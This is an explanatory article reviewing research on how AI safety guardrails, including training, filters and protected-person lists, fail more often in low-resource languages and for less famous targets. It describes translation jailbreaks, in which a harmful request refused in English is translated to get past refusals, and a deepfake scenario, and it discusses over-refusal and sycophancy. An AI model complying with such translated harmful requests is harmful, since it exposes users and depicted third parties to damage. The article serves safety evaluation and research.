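# Uneven protection by AI safety guardrails across languages, countries and less famous people

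## What are safety guardrails, and what does uneven protection mean?

Safety guardrails are measures AI companies use to stop their systems from producing harmful text, images, video and voices. Some are part of a model's training, while others are separate programs, stored lists or rules for users. Protection is uneven when guardrails work better against some harmful requests than against equivalent ones, depending on the language of the request, the country it concerns, or how well known its target is. For instance, an image generator might refuse to fake a photograph of a president but fake the same scene with a town councillor.

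In the broad sense, "guardrail" covers any measure meant to stop a harmful request from leading to harm, though some engineers use the word only for filters. The International AI Safety Report (2026), a scientific review guided by more than 100 experts, generally uses "safeguard" instead.

### One request and what might stop it

A week before a county assembly election in Kenya, a local man who wants to ruin a candidate might ask an image generator, in Swahili, for a realistic photograph of her taking a bribe. The result would be a deepfake, which is an AI-made image, video or audio clip in which a person appears to do or say something they never did or said.

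The earliest guardrail is added during training, months before a user types anything. After a model has learned from huge amounts of text or images, its developers train it further. People rate its answers, and the training favours the kind they rate highly. Refusal training teaches the model to decline harmful requests. Developers also write trick requests that get bad answers out of the model, then train it to handle them properly. All of this training depends on examples. If nearly all of them are in English, refusal has to carry over to Swahili without direct training, and Yong, Ermis and colleagues (2025) warn in *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* that it may not.

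Filters are separate programs that check requests or outputs and block those they classify as harmful. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) describes one way to connect them to a chatbot. An input filter scores each request for harmfulness and blocks it if the score is above an upper threshold. If the score falls in a middle range, the model may answer, but an output filter checks the answer before the user sees it. Every request therefore ends in one of four ways: the input filter blocks it, the model refuses, the output filter blocks the answer, or the user gets the answer.

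*Beyond Training* (2026) catalogues company controls and shows that commercial systems set this up differently. Anthropic runs classifiers on its own servers that can halt an answer. Google's cloud service lets customers adjust filters for hate speech, dangerous content, harassment and sexually explicit material. OpenAI supplies a framework for input and output checks, but application developers write the rules, so two applications using the same model can protect people differently. Language matters at this layer because filters, like models, learn from examples. Country also matters. A fake bribery photograph does not fit neatly into any of Google's four adjustable categories, and a filter for election content would need to recognise that an unfamiliar name belongs to a candidate in a Kenyan county.

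Some image generators use a language model to rewrite each request into a fuller description before the image model receives it. The company can use this step to remove a real person's name. A request for a picture of a named woman with an envelope, for example, would then produce a woman who doesn't particularly resemble anyone. This works only if the language model recognises the name as a real person's.

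Fame matters most directly with protected-person lists, which are stored sets of names, faces or voices that a generator is blocked from imitating. Such a list would obviously include a head of state, but it may leave out a first-time candidate for a county assembly, in which case it doesn't protect her.

If the generator makes the picture and the man posts it, the remaining safeguard is for the platform to remove it. Someone has to notice the image, report it and persuade the platform that it is fake, which is harder if few moderators read Swahili or follow the race. Staff and journalists may spot a fake of a president within minutes. After the first removal, the platform can add the image's fingerprint to a matching bank, which it uses to remove copies automatically. Some generators also put invisible watermarks in their pictures to help platforms identify them, though people can often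 remove the watermarks.

Companies deliberately layer these measures, a strategy known as defence-in-depth. *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) compares the layers to slices of Swiss cheese, where one slice covers the holes in another. If each of three layers misses one harmful request in ten, and the misses are independent, only one request in a thousand gets past all three. But the misses may not be independent. If all three layers fail for the same reason, for example because their developers had hardly any Swahili to train them on, close to one request in ten can get past all three.

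Companies look for such holes before release by red-teaming, which means having people, often with automated help, deliberately try to make the system misbehave. The companies then use the results in training. As the International AI Safety Report points out, developers need specific examples of a failure before they can train against it. The choice of testers therefore matters a lot, because a team in which nobody speaks Swahili or knows Kenyan county politics is unlikely to find the hole that the man in the example uses.

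### Why the number of speakers is a poor guide

Swahili is a low-resource language, meaning one with little digital text to train on. Such languages can have millions of speakers. *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion* (Joshi, Santy and colleagues, 2020) opens by comparing Dutch, which had about 29 million native speakers and 2 million Wikipedia articles, with Somali, which had about 18 million native speakers and 5,500 articles.

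*M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026), a test of models' proficiency in 30 languages, gives more recent figures. It lists each language's number of speakers alongside its share of the pages in Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers use to train models.

| Language | Speakers (millions) | Share of web pages (%) |
|---|---|---|
| English | over 1,500 | 41.06 |
| Japanese | 125 | 5.72 |
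| Arabic | 370 | 0.65 |
| Icelandic | 0.37 | 0.038 |
| Tagalog | 80 | 0.010 |
| Kinyarwanda | 13 | 0.003 |

Tagalog has more than two hundred times as many speakers as Icelandic but about a quarter as many pages. Both languages use the Latin alphabet, so the counting software's probable undercount of pages in non-Latin scripts cannot explain the gap. Burkert and colleagues point to the Philippine internet, which runs largely on English. Swahili is in a similar position. *FineWeb2* (2025), a large collection of web text for training models, contains about 570 million words of Swahili and 6.6 billion of Estonian, the language of a country with fewer than one and a half million people.

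Besides raw text, refusal training and filters need labelled data, meaning examples that someone has marked as harmful or harmless. A language can have plenty of raw text but little labelled data. *The Annotation Bottleneck in Persian Text NLP* (2026) argues that this is true of Persian, which has a slightly larger share of web pages than Arabic but a shortage of labelled text. A model could therefore learn to write fluent Persian but see very few Persian examples of what to refuse.

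The term "low-resource language" has drawn complaints. *Endangered Languages are not Low-Resourced!* (2021) objects that no threshold was ever set for it and that researchers have applied it even to work on Chinese and Arabic. *The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages* (2024) reviewed 150 papers and found that the most common criterion was a lack of data, especially labelled data, though some papers used the number of speakers or a lack of software tools. It is therefore worth checking which languages a study means by "low-resource".

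### Putting a number on the gap

The coverage gap is the difference in guardrail failure rate between one group and a reference group, on equivalent requests:

coverage gap = P(unsafe output | harmful request, group g) − P(unsafe output | harmful request, reference group)

P(A | B) is the probability of A given B. Group g might be requests in Swahili, with English as the reference. It could also be requests about a Kenyan county election, compared with a US presidential one, or pictures of local politicians, compared with heads of state. A gap of zero means equal protection, and a positive gap means that group g has less. Both rates are useful alongside the gap, because a rise from 1% to 5% and a rise from 50% to 54% both give a gap of four percentage points, but the first is a fivefold increase.

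The word "equivalent" in the definition is hard to apply because a translated request may have the same literal content without being equally offensive. Yong and colleagues give the example of "banana", which in South-East Asia can be a slur against people of Asian descent whom the speaker accuses of having adopted Western values. A test set translated from English would never include it. Yong and colleagues also warn that a good average over ten languages can hide one in which the model is dangerous. This is a reason to calculate the gap for each language separately rather than for all "non-English" languages together.

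A model can also have a low rate of unsafe output because it misunderstands harmful requests and produces nonsense. A scoring method that looks only for harmful help will count that nonsense as safe. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) says of its own scoring that harmfulness alone can overstate safety in languages that a model handles poorly. A model that scores as safe only because it misunderstands has effectively no guardrail in that language, and it may become more dangerous as its command of the language improves.

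Guardrails can fail in the other direction too. Over-refusal means declining a request that is harmless or legitimate, often because it looks like a harmful one on the surface. A programmer who asks how to kill a Python process, an example from *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), only wants to close a program. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) counts a false refusal whenever a harmless request gets no answer, whether a filter or the model was responsible, because the distinction makes no difference to the user. The matching measure is:

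over-refusal gap = P(refusal | harmless request, group g) − P(refusal | harmless request, reference group)

The same group of users can get both more unsafe answers and more needless refusals than another group. Across different models, the two problems can trade off. *PowerBench* (2026) cites earlier tests in which the models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more safe ones. In the following example, which uses invented numbers, a company sends its chatbot 200 harmful and 200 harmless requests in English, then the same 400 in another language, called Language B in the table.

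| Invented figures | English | Language B |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe answers to 200 harmful requests | 10 (5%) | 50 (25%) |
| Refusals of 200 harmless requests | 8 (4%) | 30 (15%) |

The coverage gap is 25 − 5 = 20 percentage points, and the over-refusal gap is 15 − 4 = 11. Speakers of Language B get more dangerous answers and more needless refusals. Almost none of this would show in the overall refusal rate. If the chatbot refused every harmful request that it did not answer unsafely, it refused 198 of the 400 English requests (49.5%) and 180 of the 400 in Language B (45%).

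Making the filter stricter in Language B would reduce one problem and worsen the other. When a filter works well in a language, harmful requests score high and harmless ones score low, so a threshold between them separates the two. When it works badly, the scores overlap, so lowering the threshold blocks more of both kinds of request and raising it blocks fewer of both. To reduce both errors at the same time, the company has to improve the filter or the model in that language.

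### Who gets hurt, and how often someone tries

Sometimes the victim is the user, such as someone who asks in Swahili about a drug overdose and gets an answer that could kill them. In other cases the victim is a third person whom the output depicts or makes false claims about, such as the candidate in the bribery photograph or the target of a sexual deepfake (an AI-made sexual image or video of a real person who did not consent). That person may never have used an image generator, and may learn of the fake only when other people do.

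Who is exposed by a language gap depends on whether the harm falls on the user or on a third person. When a chatbot gives dangerous advice in Swahili, the harm falls mainly on people who use it in Swahili. When someone uses an image generator to harm a third person, the attacker chooses the language. If the generator refuses a request in English but accepts it in Swahili, an attacker with a translation tool can still use it against a woman in Ohio. The resulting picture does the same harm whatever language the request was in, so the language with the weakest guardrail can set the level of protection for everyone.

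It is also necessary to keep exposure, which is how often people try to target someone, apart from protection, which is how often a guardrail stops the attempt. Harm depends on both:

expected harmful outputs = number of attempts × P(unsafe output | harmful request)

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that people make 1,000 attempts to fake a compromising picture of a president and 2% succeed, which gives 20 pictures. Ten people try the same with the county candidate and 60% succeed, which gives six. The president is far better protected but has more fakes in circulation, because far more people tried to make them. The coverage gap captures only the second factor in the formula, the success rate. A count of fakes found online cannot separate the two factors, because the attempts that a guardrail stopped leave nothing online to count.

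## How much weaker are guardrails in low-resource languages?

In most published tests, language models give unsafe answers more often in low-resource languages than in English. The difference is tens of percentage points for some models and close to zero for others, and a few models do worse in English. Some of this variation reflects real differences between models, but some comes from how researchers translate the requests, judge the answers and calculate the rates.

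### The first measurements

The best-known figure in this field, 79%, comes from *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (Yong, Menghini and Bach, 2023), which tested what was then OpenAI's strongest model. The researchers used Google Translate to translate 520 harmful instructions from AdvBench, a public English collection, into twelve other languages. They translated GPT-4's answers back into English, and human readers marked each one as help, refusal or unclear. GPT-4 helped less than 1% of the time in English, 53% in Zulu, 43% in Scots Gaelic, 29% in Hmong and 16% in Guarani.

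The 79% figure is the share of instructions for which at least one of the four languages got help, so it describes an attacker who tries all four. For someone who writes only in Zulu, the figure is 53%. Summaries tend to miss this distinction. For example, *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026) compares the 79% with a figure of under 15% for high-resource languages, but the 15% counts each language separately. The table gives both counts for each group of languages; the averages are calculated from the paper's results for single languages.

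| Languages | Help rate, average of the four | Help in at least one of the four |
|---|---|---|
| Zulu, Scots Gaelic, Hmong, Guarani (low-resource) | 35% | 79% |
| Ukrainian, Bengali, Thai, Hebrew (mid-resource) | 8% | 22% |
| Mandarin, Arabic, Italian, Hindi (high-resource) | 3% | 11% |

The gap is large on either count. About two thirds of GPT-4's answers in Guarani and Hmong were unclear, often because the model named the language or translated the instruction into English instead of acting on it, so the low rate in Guarani is not a sign of better protection.

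Two other early studies reached similar conclusions. Deng and colleagues (2024) found that prompts in low-resource languages were about three times as likely to draw out harmful content as prompts in high-resource ones. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) points out that this held even for users who were just asking in their own language, with no intent to get around the guardrails. Shen and colleagues (2024) also found more unsafe answers in lower-resource languages, but Lemofouet and colleagues note that the same study found models followed instructions less reliably in those languages. So a model may be more likely to help with a harmful request in such a language, but worse at carrying it out.

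The models in all three studies are long superseded, and there are signs that the gap has since shrunk. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, on 75 harmful requests in six languages. The model gave no unsafe answers in English, but it answered unsafely 35 out of 375 times (9.3%) in the other five languages. The rate was highest in Swahili and Bengali (10.7% each). The paper contrasts this with the 79% for GPT-4 and suggests that two more years of multilingual safety training made the difference. The 35% average is a fairer comparison, since it also counts one language at a time. But the models, requests and judges all differ, so the comparison can't show how much any one company has improved.

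### Ten models in 79 languages

*Global Security Blind Spots* (Migone, October 2026) is the widest recent test, covering ten widely used models in English and 78 low-resource languages. Among harmful requests that a model had answered safely in English, between 21.9% and 44.4% on average got an unsafe answer after translation. The failures were concentrated in broadly the same language families for every model.

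Migone is vice-president of research and innovation at Welo Data, which sells multilingual training data for AI and so has a commercial interest in evidence that models need more of it. In a January press release, Welo Data (2026) announced results from what appears to be the same test, which it had already described in *The Hidden Flaw in LLM Safety* (2025). The company took its prompts from five public collections, translated them with commercial software, and checked the translations through human review and sampling. An automatic grader then labelled about 210,000 answers as safe or unsafe. If this is the same test, the answers date from 2025 and none of the ten models is current.

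Welo Data's article also reports that the Niger-Congo family, which includes Swahili, Yoruba and Zulu, and the Nilo-Saharan family, which includes Luo, had 60–90% higher odds of an unsafe answer than low-resource Indo-European languages did. The rate of unsafe answers rises by less than that, because odds are not probabilities. If a model gives unsafe answers 20% of the time in an Indo-European language, the odds are 1 to 4, and raising them by 60–90% gives a rate of 29–32%. A language's usual word order made no meaningful difference. The company concludes that the pattern follows how much data exists for each family. This is plausible, but machine translation also tends to be better for families with more data, so translation quality could explain the pattern too.

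### What a bypass rate measures

Migone's measure is the bypass rate:

bypass rate = P(unsafe answer in language L | safe answer to the same request in English)

A plain count of unsafe answers in Igbo would include requests that the model also answers unsafely in English. Excluding those requests leaves only the failures that appeared with translation. This suits the threat Migone has in mind, where someone gets a refusal in English, pastes the request into a translation tool and tries again.

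A bypass rate can be much larger than the coverage gap because it counts cases where the response goes from safe to unsafe when the request is translated, but ignores cases that go the other way. In the following invented example, two models each receive 1,000 harmful requests in English and then in Language B.

| Invented figures | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe answers in English | 50 (5%) | 400 (40%) |
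| Safe answers in English | 950 | 600 |
| Of those, unsafe in Language B | 209 (22%) | 132 (22%) |
| All unsafe answers in Language B | 250 (25%) | 420 (42%) |
| Coverage gap | 20 points | 2 points |

Models X and Y have the same bypass rate, but Model X is far less safe in Language B than in English, while Model Y is about equally unsafe in both. Translation made Model Y's responses unsafe for 132 requests and safe for 112 others, so the changes nearly cancel out.

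Chance also adds to the bypass rate. Suppose a model answers a borderline request unsafely one time in five, whatever the language. If it answers safely in English, there is still a one-in-five chance that it will answer unsafely when asked again, whether in English or another language. Asking each English question twice would show how much of a bypass rate is due to chance.

Something like Model Y seems to exist. Welo Data grouped its ten models by how much their overall rate of unsafe answers rose outside English. The rate rose by 20–25 percentage points in the worst group, about 15 in another, and 6–9 in a third. It rose by less than 6 points in the fourth group because those models were unsafe in every language. If the article and the paper draw on the same answers, models with coverage gaps under 10 points still had bypass rates above 20%.

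### Garbled translations and unstable rankings

Machine translation is generally worst in languages with little text, so requests translated into those languages are the most likely to reach the model garbled. Garbling could skew the results in either direction. A request might lose the words that would have prompted a refusal, or it might lose its harmful meaning altogether, and a grader can easily misjudge an answer to nonsense.

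Migone tested all ten models on the same translated requests, so bad translations would tend to make the same languages look dangerous for every model, which is the pattern Migone found. Migone accepts that the shared ordering of languages is confounded with translation quality, so we can't safely conclude from the study that Niger-Congo languages have the weakest guardrails. But the models also differed in which languages they failed in. These differences survived every control Migone applied, and bad translation doesn't readily explain them because the models received identical text.

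The ranking of the models is even less reliable. Migone calculated the bypass rates from the same answers under three conditioning schemes, which are different ways of taking account of which requests were safe in English. Although all three are meant to estimate the same quantity, nine of the ten models changed rank between schemes.

This probably happens because the bypass rate covers only requests that a model answered safely in English, so each model is tested on a different set. A cautious model refuses nearly everything in English, so its set includes cleverly disguised requests. A permissive model fails many of those in English, which leaves mostly blatant requests that are easy to refuse in any language.

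In an invented example, two models each receive 100 blatant requests and 100 disguised ones. The cautious model answers all 200 safely in English. After translation it fails on 10 of the blatant requests and 50 of the disguised ones, so its bypass rate is 60/200, or 30%. The permissive model answers all the blatant requests safely in English but only 20 of the disguised ones. After translation it fails on 20 of the blatant requests and 12 of those 20 disguised ones, so its bypass rate is 32/120, or 27%. The permissive model has the lower bypass rate even though it fails more often on both blatant requests (20% against 10%) and disguised ones (60% against 50%).

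Suppose the researcher keeps only the 120 requests that both models answered safely in English. If the cautious model fails on 10 of the 20 disguised requests that remain, its rate becomes 20/120, or 17%, and the two models' ranking reverses. A chatbot's rank in a table of bypass rates is therefore a poor basis for choosing one to use in Hausa or Khmer.

### Tests with checked translations and newer models

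If poor translation alone caused the gap, correcting the translations should close it. In *Lost in Translation?*, Shukla, Sharma and colleagues (2026) partly tested this. They machine-translated 280 harmful prompts into five Indian languages, and bilingual students then compared each translation with the English and corrected it. Three open models answered the prompts, and a fourth model judged the answers.

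| Language | Unsafe answers (%) | Refusals (%) |
|---|---|---|
| English | 4.7 | 39.3 |
| Hindi | 6.1 | 43.8 |
| Assamese | 10.2 | 29.9 |
| Marathi | 10.4 | 40.7 |
| Kannada | 21.1 | 21.4 |
| Gujarati | 22.0 | 22.0 |

The gap remained after the checking. It is small for Hindi and large for Kannada and Gujarati, but most of it comes from one model. Llama-3-8B gave unsafe answers more than 45% of the time in Kannada and Gujarati, accounting for at least two thirds of the average unsafe rate in each. GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI, rarely gave unsafe answers.

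In Shukla and colleagues' results, the share of answers that are neither refusals nor clearly harmful is 56% in English, 50% in Hindi and 56% in Gujarati. These figures don't support their argument that this "gray zone" grows sharply in the Indian languages.

Differences between models are just as striking for Swahili. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) measured how often three models refused harmful requests:

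| Refusal rate (%) | English | Arabic | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 89.5 | 82.5 | 22.9 |
| Second model | 97.9 | 93.5 | 86.2 |
| Third model | 92.7 | 79.7 | 38.6 |

The drop from English to Swahili is 67 points for one model and 12 for another. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), a joint testing exercise, also found a gap between its two test models, of up to 31 points in Swahili. Protection was generally weaker outside English, but the worst results were not confined to low-resource languages. For at least one of the models, only about half the answers to attempted jailbreaks were acceptable in Japanese and Korean, as in Swahili. In several languages, the models also gave some of the harmful instructions after a warning, which is hard to capture with a simple safe-or-unsafe label.

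Guardrails can also be weaker in some major languages when the input is speech. *RedVox* (2026) tested spoken prompts in five languages on eight systems. The rate of unsafe responses was 5.1% in English and 10.0% in the other languages, with most of the difference coming from open models. Voxtral, an open model, had a rate of 28% in Spanish and French, about 15 points above its English rate. The commercial systems all had overall rates of 3.1% or lower.

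Some of the most dramatic figures come from very small tests. *LSR* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash refused about 90% of harmful prompts in English, 55% in Yoruba, 50% in Igbo, 40% in Hausa and 35% in Igala, a Nigerian language with about two million speakers. The test used only 14 prompts per language, so a single answer changes the rate by about seven points, more than the difference between Yoruba and Igbo. The drop from English is too big to be explained by one or two answers, but the order of the four African languages could easily be luck, even though it matches the paper's estimate of how much training text each language has.

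### When a safe score only means that the model did not understand

Some models look safe in a language only because they can barely use it, and *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026) gives an extreme example. An open model with no extra training in Hausa had a 100% refusal rate on 500 harmful Hausa prompts. A second model rated the quality of 96.2% of those refusals as low and 0.4% as high. Inspection showed that the open model had often not engaged with the prompt at all. It was also unhelpful on 74.4% of harmless Hausa requests.

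*TukaBench* (2026), a test in African languages, counts "deflected" answers, which miss the point of the request, separately from harmful ones. Igbo and Chichewa are both in the test's lowest tier for resources, but Igbo had far more deflection. When deflected and harmful answers are combined, failures are more common in languages with fewer resources, as expected. Swahili had the highest rate of outright refusal.

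The same problem affects strong commercial systems, though less often. OpenAI's GPT-realtime2 was the safest system in *RedVox*, but 9.9% of its responses were safe only because it had misunderstood the speech. Counts of unsafe answers probably understate how much weaker guardrails are in the languages that models handle worst.

### What the developers report

AI companies also test their own models in several languages, and their results seem to vary much less by language. Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview on single harmful requests in Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian, and found minimal differences between them. This is consistent with the outside studies. Yong and colleagues classed Arabic, Hindi and Mandarin as high-resource, and even in 2023 GPT-4 helped with harmful requests in those languages less than 7% of the time. The large gaps are mostly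 in languages like Zulu, Igbo and Gujarati, which Anthropic's test did not include.

In February 2026, with Claude Sonnet 4.6, Anthropic began including results for several low-resource languages in its multilingual tests. These results compare the model's accuracy in each language with its accuracy in English, so they don't measure whether it refuses the requests it should.

OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra gives safer answers than its predecessor to difficult requests taken from real use and red-teaming, with fewer needless refusals. This overall gain could come from English alone or from every language equally.

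A company and an outside researcher could find different gaps in the same model for several reasons besides their choice of languages, including their choice of prompts. Outside researchers often translate public English collections such as AdvBench, which has been available since 2023. Developers have had years to train their models on requests like these, mostly in English, so the English score may overstate how safe the model is in English and make the gap look wider. Difficult requests from real use would probably lower the English score and narrow the gap, but the model would be no safer in languages such as Igbo.

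Most of the studies above rely on a language model to judge whether an answer is unsafe, and these judges also work less well in some languages. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* cites a test in 28 languages in which models had trouble recognising subtle harms that depend on context. If a judge misses harm in Kannada, the guardrail looks better in that language than it is. The joint testing exercise guarded against this in its refusal figures by letting a human annotator overrule the model.

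Results can also depend on whether a study tests the model alone or the product built around it. A researcher who downloads an open model usually runs it without any filters, while users of a commercial chatbot get the model along with its filters and a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions from the company. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the safety instructions in its chatbot's system prompt improved the handling of harmful requests. The two are the same model with different safeguards, and Anthropic notes which version it used for each test. Shukla and colleagues found that some models wrote harmful answers that a separate filter then blocked. The filter protects the user in such cases, but a study of whether refusal training carried over to Kannada would count them as failures.

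### Do filters work equally well in every language?

A filter could make up for weak refusals in a low-resource language if it works in that language. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* lists PolyGuard as supporting 17 languages and Qwen3Guard as supporting 119, but notes that the multilingual training data for such filters relies heavily on machine translations of English examples. A filter may therefore work poorly even in a language it officially supports.

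In UbuntuGuard, a 2026 test in ten African languages, one model's F1 score dropped from 36.94 in English to 1.41 in the African-language tests, according to *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026). F1 combines the share of violations that a filter catches with the share of its alarms that are correct, and a perfect score is 100. The model was already poor in English and was practically useless in the African languages. Models with broad training did better than those built specifically for safety.

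Mozilla.ai, which develops open-source AI tools, ran a more detailed comparison in English and Farsi, described in *Evaluating Multilingual, Context-Aware Guardrails*. Three chatbots answered 30 questions that asylum seekers or the officials interviewing them might ask, each in both languages. Three filters then scored the answers against a policy on matters such as accuracy, safety and dignity, which had equivalent English and Farsi versions. A researcher fluent in Farsi also scored the answers by hand for comparison.

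One of the filters, FlowJudge, scores answers from 1 (harmful) to 5 (safe). The table shows its average score across the two versions of the policy.

| Chatbot | Human score, English answers | Human score, Farsi answers | FlowJudge, English answers | FlowJudge, Farsi answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4.53 | 4.31 | 4.90 | 4.70 |
| GPT-4o | 3.93 | 3.66 | 4.36 | 4.60 |
| Mistral Small | 4.10 | 3.55 | 4.53 | 4.74 |

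The researcher rated the Farsi answers lower than the English ones for all three chatbots. FlowJudge also scored Gemini's Farsi answers lower, but it scored those from GPT-4o and Mistral Small higher. Farsi users of those two chatbots therefore got worse answers and had a more lenient filter.

Glider, another of the filters, often scored the same answer differently when the researchers switched the policy from English to Farsi. Its score moved by two or more points on a five-point scale in 36% to 53% of cases, depending on the chatbot. Its explanations sometimes included names and terms that weren't in the answer, and this happened more often when Farsi was involved. FlowJudge's scores hardly moved when the policy changed language, but Mozilla.ai suspects that this reflects general leniency rather than good judgement.

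The third filter ran on GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, and passed or failed each answer. Changing the language of the policy changed its verdict in 10% to 21% of cases. Its clearest errors were in English. Under the English policy, it failed 11 of Mistral Small's 30 English answers, none of which the human researcher had failed.

This was a small test with one human scorer, and Mozilla.ai ran two of the filters only once. The questions were ordinary requests for help rather than attempts to cause harm, so the results are weak evidence of how often a filter would stop a harmful request in Farsi. They do show that a company can translate its safety policy faithfully and still enforce a different one. Knowing the user's situation matters as much as language. For example, advising someone to contact their home country's embassy looks harmless under a generic policy, but it could expose a political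 asylum seeker to persecution.

### Models with no gap, or a reversed one

*Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Koyejo, 2026) found that 22 of 61 model configurations were more vulnerable in English than in low-resource languages.

However, a model can score equally across languages and still serve users poorly. The flat group in Welo Data's test was equally unsafe in every language. GPT-OSS-20B gave almost no unsafe answers in any of the languages in *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), but the paper attributes this to broad refusal, since the model also refused many harmless requests in every language.

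The result can also depend on which part of a system researchers test. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* gave ten models harmful requests in seven languages, along with a tool they could call for information. When Qwen-3.5-27B answered without calling the tool, it never gave a harmful answer in any of the seven languages, but it did give some after calling the tool. When Gemma-4-31B answered without calling the tool, 1.7% to 24.5% of its answers were harmful, depending on the language, with the highest rate in Igbo.

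If nobody has tested a model in a given low-resource language, the evidence supports expecting weaker protection than in English, but it doesn't support any standard figure for the gap, whether Deng and colleagues' threefold risk or the 79% from 2023. The three models tested in Swahili all refused at least about nine in ten harmful requests in English, and those scores would not have shown which of them refused fewer than one in four in Swahili.

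## Why does safety training in English carry over poorly to other languages?

Developers do most of their safety training in English and rely on the model to apply it in other languages. This works well for some languages and hardly at all for others. The likely causes are hard to separate because they tend to occur together. A language with little text online usually also has few safety examples and poor machine translation.

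### Little text to learn from

A model gets most of its knowledge of a language from pretraining, before any safety training. Refusal training in English can then carry over only if the model processes a harmful request in another language much like its English equivalent. *LASA* (2026) shows that this can happen in the middle layers, or steps, of a model's processing. Requests with the same meaning had similar internal representations there, whatever their language, while in the early and late layers requests in the same language had similar representations. If a model was trained on too little Tajik to match a Tajik request with its English equivalent in the middle layers, its English refusal training may have no effect on the answer.

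*All Languages Matter* (2023), an early test of four models, found that the languages with the most unsafe responses, such as Bengali and Hindi, were generally those with the least pretraining text. But the amount of text can't be the whole explanation. In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), Llama-3.1-8B received the same 572 harmful requests in 14 languages. It complied with 25% in Japanese but only 10% in Thai, which has far less text online.

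How well safety training carries over also depends heavily on the model. In 2026, Silva and Westphall tested eight chat models specialised in Portuguese, Italian, Swedish or Bulgarian with harmful requests in thirteen languages. The success rate of attacks depended mostly on the model, although they had expected it to be higher in languages very different from the model's own. *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (2026) compared two small open models in English and 11 other languages. One model's refusal rate for harmful requests fell from 94% in English to 74% in Turkish. The other model refused harmful requests at a largely stable rate across languages, but it refused more harmless requests outside English.

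### Few examples of what to refuse

In *Safety of Large Language Models Beyond English*, Krasnodębska, Dziewulska and colleagues (2026) reviewed 43 papers on multilingual safety. They cite an earlier survey in which 78.5% of the safety datasets were entirely in English. For their own review, they chose datasets that covered other languages. Of these, 89.7% included at least one of the world's best-resourced languages, but only 7.7% included any language with virtually no digital text. These are public research datasets, many of them built for testing, so they are only a rough guide to what companies use in training.

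In *The Language Barrier* (2024), Shen and colleagues gave models safety training in one language and then in several, but the weaknesses in low-resource languages remained in both cases. This suggests that missing examples are not the only problem, and that refusal examples do limited good in a language the model barely knows. *Who Bridges Safety?* (2026) reports that the parts of a model that support safe refusal in high-resource languages overlap only slightly with those that do so in other languages, which may explain why English training doesn't fill the gap.

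Models built for particular languages give some idea of what better coverage can achieve. Shah, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure*, tested six open models in 38 languages. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong or propose something harmful. For each prompt, the researchers wrote one reply that went along with the user and one that disagreed or refused, then measured which the model rated as more probable. The table shows how often four of the models favoured the sycophantic reply.

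| Sycophantic choices (%) | High-resource languages | Low-resource languages | Languages almost absent from chat training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.1 | 31.5 | 35.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 28.0 | 52.8 | 57.2 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 26.0 | 26.9 | 39.2 |
| Sarvam-M | 20.5 | 19.5 | 56.8 |

Sarvam-M is built for Indian languages, several of which are in the low-resource group. It did as well in that group as in high-resource languages, but it did badly in languages such as Khmer and Lao. Gemma 3, which also has broad language coverage, shows a milder version of the same pattern.

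These figures may not measure lost safety training. The gap was about as large for neutral topics such as technology and entertainment as for illegal activities and drug use. A model that is bad at telling two Khmer replies apart would produce this result even if its safety training had carried over perfectly.

### Reward models that judge other languages less well

People can't rate every answer a chatbot gives during training, so developers often train a reward model to predict which answers people would prefer, then use its scores to train the chatbot. If the reward model can't distinguish a good refusal from a harmful answer in Bengali, it will sometimes score the harmful one higher.

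*M-RewardBench* (2024) tested how well reward models could pick the better of two answers in 23 languages besides English. The models did significantly worse than in English, and they were more accurate in languages with more resources and better translations. *mR3* (2025) still described a gap. But the newer reward models and judges in *CroCo* (2026) outperformed the earlier ones across languages, so weak reward models may be becoming a less important cause. These tests don't show how many unsafe answers a better reward model would have prevented.

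### Words split into many tokens

A tokenizer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, before a model processes it. A common English word is often a single token, while a word in another language may take several. *Defragmenting Language Models* (2026) ran one tokenizer on the same texts in 111 languages and found that Hindi needed more than four times as many tokens as English. A language's script predicted the number of tokens better than the amount of data available in that language did.

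Shah and colleagues argue that this splitting damages safety because a model represents the meaning of fragmented words less accurately and so fails to refuse when it should. General-purpose models such as Mistral were more sycophantic in languages with more tokens per word. The researchers call the success of Sarvam-M and Gemma 3 causal evidence for their theory, since both have tokenizers suited to Indian scripts. But both models were also trained more on Indian languages, so either the tokenizers or the extra training could explain their success.

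*The Token Tax* (2025) found that models were less accurate in languages with more tokens per word, but notes that these languages also tend to have less training data, which makes the two effects hard to separate. *Vowel Signs Are Not Letters* (2026) describes a tokenizer defect that can be mistaken for a shortage of data. It affects scripts such as Devanagari, in which most vowels are marks attached to consonants. A team that misdiagnoses the defect may spend a small budget on collecting text that can't help.

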